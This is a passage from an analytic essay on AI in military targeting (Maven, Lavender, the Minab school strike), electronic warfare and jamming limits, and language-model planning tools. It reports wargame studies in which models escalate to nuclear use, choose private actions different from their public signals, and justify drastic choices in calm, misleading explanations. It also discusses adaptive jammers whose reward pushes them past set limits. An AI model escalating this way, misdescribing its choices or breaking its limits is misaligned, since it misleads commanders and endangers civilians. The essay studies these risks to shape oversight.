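Maven's accuracy is less impressive. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. In 2024, Bloomberg reported a similar figure for tanks, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the same army corps. The software may well have improved since then. These figures cover object recognition, so they don't show how often Maven nominates the wrong target.

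The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays a Washington Post report that Maven generated and prioritized targets in the Iran campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said publicly that AI helped his staff get through huge amounts of information and that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Both statements can be true, because a person can have final authority over a list that a machine wrote.

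### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has confirmed that it uses Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora), which reportedly proposes mainly buildings as targets. In November 2023, the army described Gospel on its website as a tool for producing targets quickly and said that a person compares its recommendations with their own identification. A few months earlier, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that the army's AI-assisted target directorate produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where the army had previously produced about 50 a year.

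Lavender reportedly nominates people as targets, and almost everything known about its use comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. According to them, the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

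The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because, as Nadibaidze and colleagues point out, it is difficult to establish the precise role of such software in a particular attack without privileged access. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that scores people is close to what the officers described. It is also about whether analysts really examined each name, and on that the two accounts contradict each other.

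If, as reported, the list had 37,000 names and 10 percent were wrong, it included 3,700 people by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, however, and nobody outside the army knows what counted as "correct" in the sample. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review the list in about 206 hours. At half an hour a name, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about a year's work for ten analysts. Checking only that a target is male catches women the software listed by mistake but misses men listed by mistake, such as drivers, cousins and grocers.

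### Ukrainian targeting software

Ukraine's armed forces use several programs for different parts of the table. Delta, a defence ministry system, puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared map. GIS Arta, at the bottom end of the table, assigns targets that have already been found to suitable guns nearby. The Times of London reported in 2022 that GIS Arta cut the time from finding a target to firing from 20 minutes to about one. Matching a gun to a known position mostly requires range tables and a list of who has ammunition, so the program may use little or no AI.

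Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets, because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no data, but he sells this technology and has little reason to understate how well it works.

Ukraine's experience is the most encouraging for automation, but it doesn't transfer easily. Many of the targets there are guns and vehicles near a front line, often filmed live by a drone, so a soldier can look at the target moments before firing. If the target is a building deep inside another country, on a list compiled months ago, nobody will look at it just before the strike unless someone arranges it.

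### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The provincial governor said the school was hit at 10.45 am, an hour after the air strikes began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Bloomberg reports that two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

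The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 a wall separated the two and each had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, and the school had its own website.

By March, an early Pentagon review had found a US "targeting error", as Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. In the mission's view, US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were reckless about it. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.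 "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a conviction requires, and the finding isn't binding.

US officials have blamed outdated intelligence for the military treating the school as a target. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The UN mission gave a somewhat different reason, though both could be true. It said the US relied on intelligence about a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

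NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite pictures that didn't show the school. But if the pictures were taken seven years before the strike, in 2019, they should have shown the walls and the pitch. Perhaps they were already seven years old when someone first used them, or perhaps nobody recognized what they showed.

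People also removed some of the checks. The same officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it isn't clear that it would have caught the error.

The evidence about AI's role is weaker than many headlines suggest. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why staff expected this. Bloomberg did not name the officials, who were describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials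 told Semafor in March that humans were to blame because people had supplied the stale data. The New Indian Express notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", which goes beyond the Bloomberg story it summarizes.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether the military had used AI to identify the Minab school as a target and whether a person had verified it. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the inquiry's report would not be released until after 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Later that month David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call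 in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the role of AI as unresolved. Petraeus is probably right about the final decision, since nobody has produced evidence against it, but his statement doesn't answer the lawmakers' question about how the school got onto the target list.

### Software that takes targets off the list

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. The person said these functions have already caught some anomalies. NDTV reported that targeting experts have suggested a simpler check that automatically compares the intelligence with public sites such as Google Maps.

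These functions deserve a looser limit than nomination does, even though they add more AI to a process that may already rely on it too much. Wrongly putting a hold on a barracks takes up an hour of an analyst's time to confirm what the building is, whereas wrongly nominating a school could kill children. For fixed sites, software could reasonably suspend a nomination by itself and tell a person afterwards (level 7), but only a person could restore it.

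An enemy could exploit this by marking its bases as schools on public maps, so a hold should trigger a check rather than an automatic removal. The other danger is that analysts may come to believe that the software flags every stale record. They would then stop looking for stale records themselves, and an unflagged target would seem safer to strike than it is. Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag every stale record before it had these functions.

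### Where the person has to come in

The least restrictive proposal requires a human decision only before weapon release. This is consistent with Cooper's statement about final authority and with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that humans should make the final decision to use force. The best reason for it is that nothing irreversible happens earlier. The person who authorizes the launch has the latest information and can answer for the result, and the staff can use the software at full speed until then.

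That person also has the least time and reads the shortest summary. Article 57 requires verifying the target, which is usually far more feasible a week before the launch, when someone can open the original records, than a minute before. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

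A stricter rule would let software nominate objects and places but never people. Engineers can test a classifier on the visible features of tanks and launchers, but software has to infer a person's membership of a group from behaviour that many civilians share. The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a similar line for autonomous weapons. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, they are the strongest evidence for the rule.

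However, a rule that bars software from nominating people but lets it nominate buildings doesn't protect the people inside them. The target nominated at Minab was a place, so the rule would not have blocked it, whatever part the software played. A military could also easily get round the rule by having software nominate a man's house instead of the man himself.

The strictest proposal requires a person to check each site before it is nominated as a target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways come close to this by calling for review at every stage, as do Annett and Giordano by proposing earlier checkpoints. A check before nomination lets a person ask what the site is while that is still undecided. Once the site is on the list, later reviewers are less likely to ask this and tend to ask how and when to attack it.

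Critics can reply that people are slow and make the same mistakes. The wrong classification in Minab was apparently entered by a person, years before Maven was used in the campaign. A rule that only required a person's name beside each entry would not have corrected it. Software may also find a hidden launcher that analysts would have missed, and the launcher can drive away while the software waits for approval.

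The objection about speed is convincing for moving targets but weak for fixed ones. Checking 1,000 sites for half an hour each takes 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 people, and a large military planning a war can find that many. At four hours a site, the same group would finish in eight working days. If political leaders allow less time than that, they have chosen to attack unchecked sites, and the limit should require them to say so.

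The objection about repeating old mistakes is a reason to specify what the person must do. Before any person or fixed site goes on the target list, a named analyst should open the original evidence, look at a recent image, and record the image's date. Software can enforce part of this by rejecting any fixed site whose newest image is older than, say, 30 days (an invented figure). Software could nominate moving or firing weapons by itself, because they might move before an analyst could finish checking, as long as the person who authorizes the attack can see the weapon live. Every attack still needs a second decision before weapons are released, because a school day may have started since the analyst looked.

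On the patrol ship, the software may therefore follow the drone to the coast, label the truck and collect everything the navy has on the building. It may add the building to a watch list and tell the crew afterwards. It must not add the man with the phone to any list that a targeting office can read, and it must not nominate the building until an analyst ashore has checked it. If a second drone takes off from the same place and attacks, the captain can shoot it down without waiting for the analyst, but the analyst must still check the building before the software nominates it.

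## Setting the limit for electronic warfare

The patrol ship is already in a contest over radio signals, because someone is jamming its satellite navigation. Armed forces call this electronic warfare and divide it into three parts:

- Sensing. Receivers listen for other people's radars, radios and control links, and software works out what each transmitter is and where it might be. The ship transmits nothing.
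- Protection. The crew keep their own signals usable, for example by moving a radio to a frequency that nobody is jamming.
- Attack. The ship transmits energy to jam, deceive or damage an opponent's equipment. Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing supplies a false one that the receiver accepts. Lasers and microwave weapons also belong here.

If a sensing mistake produces a wrong label, the crew can still question it, but a mistaken attack can affect people outside the dispute, often without anyone on the ship noticing.

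### Why these systems learn

For decades, electronic warfare software measured a signal's frequency and timing, looked for a match in a library, and applied the response that engineers had stored with it. This was good enough while a radar used the same few signals for years. A modern radar generates its signal, or waveform, in software, so it can change it instantly. Engineers may need weeks or months to record and analyse the new waveform and update the library.

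American F-35 pilots had this problem near Ukraine in early 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, whose wing flew the missions, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that intelligence had located a Russian-made air defence radar, but the jets didn't identify it. He thought the radar might have been using a mode that nobody had recorded.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started two programmes to close this gap, one for radio links in 2010 and one for radars in 2012. In the second, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, engineers tried to build software that could work out what an unfamiliar radar was doing, create a countermeasure in flight, and judge from the radar's behaviour whether the countermeasure worked.

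The recent systems that companies and governments discuss openly are more modest. In February 2025, the arms company Raytheon announced flight tests of a receiver that uses machine learning to identify and rank radars for the pilots of older fighter jets, but doesn't jam them. In 2026, the US military has been testing counter-drone defences that combine jammers with lasers and microwaves, partly to see how commercial drones navigate once their GPS fails, according to *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026). Governments publish very little about what their fielded jammers decide alone, so outsiders can't tell how far DARPA's idea has spread.

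A jammer that learns during a mission is hard to approve in advance. It can only test whether a response works by trying it on somebody's equipment, which is already an electronic attack. It may also end up using a signal that nobody tested before the mission.

### The case for acting without asking

A radar can change its waveform in thousandths of a second, while a person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light, so no captain can approve each change.

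The effects also look mild. A crew can switch a jammer off, and nobody gets shot. Jamming may spare the captain from firing, since a drone that turns back at 5 km doesn't come within the gun's range. Under the earlier test, acting without an answer is easier to justify when a mistaken action would do little harm. The US directive's exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment fits this reasoning.

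Speed is a good reason to let software choose *how* to jam, but a much weaker reason to let it choose *whether* to start, because the crew has five minutes to make that decision. If a missile would leave the crew only 20 seconds, a person may have to decide before it appears whether to jam.

Whether the effects are really mild depends on who else is using the signal.

### Who else loses the signal

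The best figures are for satellite navigation jamming. The patrol ship's tool proposes jamming a drone's control link, which would normally affect fewer people, but nobody publishes comparable counts for control links.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reports of jamming rose by 67 percent between 2023 and 2025, and reports of spoofing by 193 percent. Reports miss most interference, though. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the UN's civil aviation agency counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses data that aircraft record automatically, and found 40 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The two datasets cover different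 flights, and solar storms or signal reflections cause some losses, but a gap this wide suggests that anyone who relies on reports will greatly underestimate the harm. IATA names military forces as the main source of deliberate interference that disrupts civil aviation.

Interference with satellite navigation also affects ships. During the first eight days of the 2026 war with Iran, Lloyd's List counted 3,719 incidents affecting 2,694 vessels in and around the Gulf. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported false tracks and intermittent signal loss near the Strait of Hormuz. Ships broadcast positions that they get from satellites, so a jammed tanker can appear in the wrong place on other crews' screens. Ships also use GPS to synchronize clocks and steady radar equipment, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against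 GNSS Interference* (2026). A navy that jams satellite navigation may therefore corrupt the information its own software needs to tell a fishing boat from an attacker.

On 14 May 2026, shortly after midnight, an air ambulance flew into a mountain ridge in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military had been jamming GPS from the White Sands Missile Range. AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, published by an American pilots' association, gives the timeline from the investigators' preliminary report:

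- 12:01: A controller asks a supervisor to have the military stop jamming.
- 12:05: The supervisor makes the call.
- 12:07: The aircraft's position data returns to normal.
- 12:10: The pilots have said they can see their destination, so controllers tell the military it may resume.
- 12:15: The aircraft crashes.

Jamming may not have caused the medical plane to crash. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that investigators won't name a cause until their final report in 2027. John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told Funk that losing GPS shouldn't lead to losing an aircraft, so "there's got to be more to it than that". The Federal Aviation Administration had also issued a warning, but it gave a centre point in coded coordinates and a radius of 240 nautical miles, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association says it isn't clear that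 the crew knew about the jamming.

Some of the jamming at White Sands apparently had a safety purpose. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests there, says the Army placed powerful jammers along the edge of the range to keep its spoofing signals from misleading civilian aircraft, according to UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). Pilots are more likely to notice that something is wrong when their GPS is jammed than when it is spoofed.

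The timeline weakens the claim that jamming is reversible. Restoring the signal took six minutes during a planned test, with everyone cooperating. An aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers 36 km in that time. Switching off the jammer also doesn't always restore navigation immediately. In IATA's sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

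Air traffic controllers had to ask the US military to pause jamming 24 times in 2017, according to Airways Magazine's *How Military GPS Jamming Affects Commercial Aviation*. In a real confrontation, there might be no controller to pass such a request to a patrol ship, and an airline pilot may not know which ship to call.

### Lost links and blank radars

Jamming can also harm the side that uses it. Analysts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine reported that Russian jammers disrupted Russian communications. If the patrol ship is flying a drone, a jammer that starts by itself could cut the link a sailor is using to control the drone.

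Cutting the control link to an opponent's drone has a similar problem. The captain hopes the drone will fly home, as many do when they lose contact. But the Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a US government safety notice, warns that GPS interference can disable this return function, along with obstacle avoidance and the software that keeps a drone out of forbidden areas. Someone is already jamming satellite navigation near the patrol ship, so if the crew also jams the control link, the drone may lose its operator and be unable to fly home.

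Jamming an armed drone is worse because it may disconnect the only person who could call off an attack. Jamming also gives armed forces a reason to build drones that don't need a link. Ukraine and Russia have both fitted some drones with software that steers them through the last part of an attack after the radio fails. If a navy jams every drone it meets, it will over time face more drones that nobody can recall.

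Other crews may also mistake jamming for the start of an attack. Air forces have often jammed radars shortly before bombing, so an operator whose screen fills with noise has some reason to expect bombs. The patrol ship's crew can hardly dismiss that reaction, since they are wondering whether their own jammed navigation means an attack is starting.

The consequences could be greatest if jamming affects a system that warns of nuclear attack. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argued in 2018 that countries increasingly use the same satellites and radars for nuclear and conventional missions. An attacker might jam a satellite to win a local battle, and the satellite's owner might take the jamming as preparation for a nuclear strike. The US Nuclear Posture Review that year listed non-nuclear attacks on US warning systems among the events that could lead the government to consider using nuclear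 weapons. A patrol ship's jammer probably can't reach such a satellite, but a more realistic concern is that it could affect an early-warning radar on the coast of a disputed strait. Software that detects only an unfamiliar radar signal can't determine what the radar is used for unless someone has supplied that information.

International law partly protects bystanders. The radio regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, require states to prevent harmful interference, but the agency's constitution lets them run military radio equipment largely as they wish.

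### The counter-drone memorandum

US policy has been moving towards faster action against drones. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance on drones over the United States. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* summarizes the guidance as giving commanders discretion to defend military airspace "against all manner of UAS threats" (UAS are drones).

In February 2026, border officers at an Army base in Texas fired a Pentagon laser at metallic party balloons they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that nobody had coordinated the operation with the FAA, which then closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. The laser worked, but the officers had misidentified the target, which faster approval of the equipment would not have prevented.

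Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires officials who review requests for counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). Anyone who rejects a request must send a signed explanation to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, and a request that gets no answer within 30 days goes to Hegseth's front office. Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals before the remaining documents are complete. Vincent found that the corrected copy of November requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

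It's reasonable to count delay as a risk, because a base without a working jammer may have to shoot or do nothing. In the earlier algebra, delay counts toward *M*, the harm from a missed action, which a cautious bureaucracy can easily forget. Under Hegseth's principles, commanders are also supposed to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov. But an official has to explain a refusal in writing, and no such duty for an approval appears in the public accounts. Over hundreds of requests, that will probably make approval the easier choice even when the two risks are equal.

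The memorandum also supports Project Spectrum Strike, AI-driven software that coordinates and authorizes the US government's use of radio frequencies and resolves conflicts between users. Permission to use a frequency isn't an order to jam anyone, but checking the request gives somebody a chance to notice that a new jammer would interfere with an airport. Software could find such conflicts faster and more thoroughly than a clerk. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether a person will still approve difficult requests. It would be sensible to require a person's approval whenever civil aviation or another country's systems are within range.

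The memorandum keeps in force the existing rules on who may use a jammer against a drone and when. These include the rules under the law that lets the department act against drones threatening certain sites in the United States, according to the Pentagon's announcement, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The memorandum also doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, according to the announcement. The memorandum may get a jammer onto the patrol ship sooner, but the captain still needs authority under the rules of engagement to switch it on near a foreign coast.

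Civil regulators have kept a role in domestic counter-drone operations. In November, five US departments agreed that the FAA would quickly assess the safety risks of proposed counter-drone systems. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the FAA may also restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The departments didn't publish the agreement.

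### Three arrangements for the patrol ship

| Arrangement | What the software may do alone | Main danger | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic frequency changes | Move the ship's own radios and radars to another frequency from a cleared list, then tell the crew | It drops a link that somebody needs, or interferes with a civilian user | Always, including the present case |
| Automatic jamming within limits approved beforehand | Start jamming when set conditions are met, and adjust the signal while it lasts | It jams a harmless drone, or a bystander, before anyone looks | Attacks by many drones at once, or attacks that leave only seconds |
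| Jamming approved each time | Prepare the jammer and propose using it | The captain answers too late | A single unidentified drone with minutes to spare |

Frequency changes are the easiest to automate. The navy can clear the list of frequencies with civil authorities before the ship sails. The software should keep the old link to the ship's own drone open until the new one works.

In the invented drone case, the captain should approve the jamming each time (level 5 in the earlier table). There is also time to check which aircraft are nearby. After approval, the software can choose and adjust the waveform by itself, because no person could do that in time.

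The case for prior approval is stronger if 12 drones approach together or if the first warning comes at 2 km. Under prior approval, the captain would sign an order earlier in the day that lets the jammer start without further approval. This can be a real decision, provided the captain knows roughly what the order will lead to.

The invented alarm figures from the peacetime stand-off (a false alarm for 2 percent of harmless approaches, and one attack in 1,000 approaches) show how much that matters. Suppose 50 aircraft and drones approach the ship each day. If every alarm starts the jammer, the ship will jam about one harmless visitor a day and meet a real attack about once every 20 days. The captain may still sign after seeing those numbers, perhaps because a missed attack could sink the ship. But if they see only "automatic defence: on/off", they won't know how often they are approving the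 jamming of harmless visitors.

### What the order has to contain

The order should fix at least four things. The figures below are invented.

**Area.** The jammer may act only against objects within 5 km, and only in a sector that faces away from the coast. The limit also has to cover everywhere the signal could disrupt a receiver, which can be far beyond the drone. If an airliner or merchant ship enters that wider area, the jammer should stop until an operator approves further jamming.

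The order needs to limit jamming power, because software rewarded only for stopping drones has an incentive to use more. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If jamming becomes harmful above a fixed strength, the distance it reaches grows with the square root of its power, so the area of sea it affects grows in proportion to its power.

**Duration.** Each transmission ends after 30 seconds unless a person renews it, and the order lapses after two hours. Without the two-hour limit, an order written for a morning attack could still be in force when the evening ferry leaves.

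**Excluded frequencies.** The jammer may never transmit on frequencies used for satellite navigation, air traffic control, distress calls, known early-warning radars or the link to the ship's own drone. The list can't exclude the approaching drone's control link, because the jammer's purpose is to block it. The captain therefore also has to accept that the drone might fly on without an operator.

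An adaptive jammer searches for effective signals, and a signal on a forbidden frequency may be very effective. A separate device that the learning software can't change should therefore block any transmission the order doesn't allow. Stating the limits in a language model's instructions isn't enough. Engineers can extend the earlier recorder test to this device by commanding the jammer to break each limit and checking that the device blocks the transmission.

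The navy can also test whether the captain understands the order before signing it. An officer describes ten scenarios in which craft approach the ship, including a lost drone, a rescue helicopter and two fishing boats with a camera drone. The captain predicts which of them will set off the jammer, and the crew then runs all ten through a simulator. If the captain gets several wrong, either the order is too complicated or the captain doesn't understand it, and the ship should go back to requiring approval for each use of the jammer.

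The order should also let any officer on the bridge switch the jammer off at once. It should require the crew to monitor a distress channel that the jammer can't affect, so that a pilot or another ship's master can ask them to stop. After such a request, the captain should keep the jammer off until the aircraft has landed or left the area, even if the other crew says it can see where it is going, as the pilots in New Mexico had said.

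## What language models do when they propose courses of action

The captain's order limits the jammer, but it doesn't explain why the patrol ship's planning tool proposed jamming, or why the tool listed warning, jamming and firing as options but not turning away.

### From a track to three proposals

The best-documented American planning tool is Thunderforge. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit awarded the prototype contract in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) collects the public statements about it. Thunderforge is supposed to process large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and compare courses of action in automated wargames. The US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific are supposed to get it first.

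Those statements contain few details about the design. But a tool that uses a language model for this job will usually work in about five steps, and each step can add its own errors.

1. Summarize. Software turns the drone's track, the jamming alert and any intelligence reports into text. Anything the summary omits is lost to every later step. If it says that navigation failed "during the approach", it also hints at a connection that nobody has established.
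2. Retrieve. A search program looks through the navy's orders and doctrine for passages that resemble the summary, and adds them to the model's input. A summary that contains the word "attack" will tend to bring up rules about answering attacks, and may miss the page about drones that have lost their way. The library may also hold last year's orders next to this year's.
3. Draft. The model receives all this with an instruction such as "propose three courses of action". It may propose a weapon the ship doesn't carry, or leave out an option that resembles nothing in the retrieved passages. It will also tend to write three options whether the situation offers two sensible ones or six.
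4. Rank. The same model, another model or a simulation compares the drafts. "Protect the ship" and "avoid an incident" are both reasonable criteria, and they can put the same three options in opposite orders.
5. Present. The tool cuts each draft to a few lines for the staff. A condition such as "only if no airliner is within 30 km" can easily disappear here.

A fluent explanation can hide any of these errors. Suppose the tool writes that jamming is proportionate, reversible and consistent with the captain's orders. An officer can look up the orders, but will find it much harder to notice that the whole argument depends on the word "hostile", which replaced a classifier's score in the first step.

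### How readily models escalate

Two experiments from 2024 started most of this research. Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

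Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites both and reports longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. They chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of them.

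The table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed each threshold.

| Model | Nuclear alerts or signals | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model filled only 14 places in the tournament (a game against itself filled two), so each place accounts for about seven percentage points. The last column also needs correcting, because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. Gemini chose its all-out war, but both of GPT-5.2's resulted from these replacements, after it had chosen a "final nuclear warning" in one game and an "expanded nuclear campaign" in the other.

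The ladder included eight options for conceding, from a minimal concession to surrender. No model chose any of them, although models that were losing sometimes used less force. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 played a side six times in open-ended games and used tactical nuclear weapons once (17 percent). It played a side eight times in games with a deadline and used them every time. The deadline may not be the whole cause, because the games with time limits also had different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. Isolating the deadline's effect would require running the same crisis with and without a time limit.

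The patrol ship's deadline also differs from those in the games, where a model that was behind at the final turn lost. The ship's deadline is the drone's arrival, and the drone may then attack or fly past with its footage.

### Calm explanations of drastic choices

In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose the expanded nuclear campaign and described it as a "controlled but decisive matching move", with strikes "strictly limited to military targets". The simulated accident then turned it into all-out war. The model had picked a limited option, so its description wasn't false. But a staff officer who read only the explanation would have seen that the plan was controlled, and might have needed a second reading to notice that it involved several nuclear strikes.

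In another game, Claude wrote in its explanation that "I may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", yet in the same turn it escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. A caveat in a tool's explanation therefore doesn't mean that its recommendation takes the caveat into account, and an officer shouldn't treat such caveats as evidence that the tool is careful.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices and explanations of six models and also included human results. These came from groups of students at US universities, who played four simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. They chose economic, security and political actions from fixed lists, and instructors graded the severity of each action. The models received the same briefings and lists.

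The models picked the same action as the students in about 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Like the students, every model chose more severe actions in the second round. Yet the models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation. The most common main theme, in about a third of them, was "strategic stability and de-escalation".

This evidence that explanations can hide escalation is weaker than it looks, because the category "strategic stability" also included deterrence, so an explanation that justified a threat as deterrence could count as stabilizing. Another language model assigned the categories, and people checked only some of its assignments.

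The comparison with people is also flawed, because the students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while a model given the published prompt chooses for both rounds in one answer. That difference could account for part of the drop in agreement. The students were not officers, and their choices were not necessarily right, so a planning tool that disagreed with them half the time might be better or worse than they were.

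### The same question, a different answer

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models every question five times, shuffling the answer choices each time, whereas a staff officer normally asks a planning tool once. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Versions with different countries and added sentences brought the total to about 380,000 responses. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, a supplier of Thunderforge, though they published the data and the results are not favorable to the technology.

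In the escalation scenarios, each model chose whether to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers.

Answers were the same across all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who received a nuclear threat as the recommended option wouldn't know that running the model again might have produced a diplomatic note.

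A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in escalation, with all five runs matching on 72 percent of the questions, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different doctrines. Jensen and colleagues found models citing those doctrines, and they don't call the difference a bias. But planning staffs also write courses of action for the enemy, to guess what it might do. The benchmark didn't test this use, but if a tool has similar tendencies there, it could make some opponents look more dangerous than others before anyone has looked at what they are doing.

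When the researchers added two sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. It didn't fall significantly for any model.

Changing the language had much bigger effects in a smaller experiment. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the final round of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. A launch always won the game, nobody could retaliate, and Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages and three situations.

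When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese ones. When its side was already winning easily, the rates were 40 percent in English and zero in Japanese. Switching from English could also raise the rate. In that same winning position, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a launch in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese, and 100 percent in French and Portuguese. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

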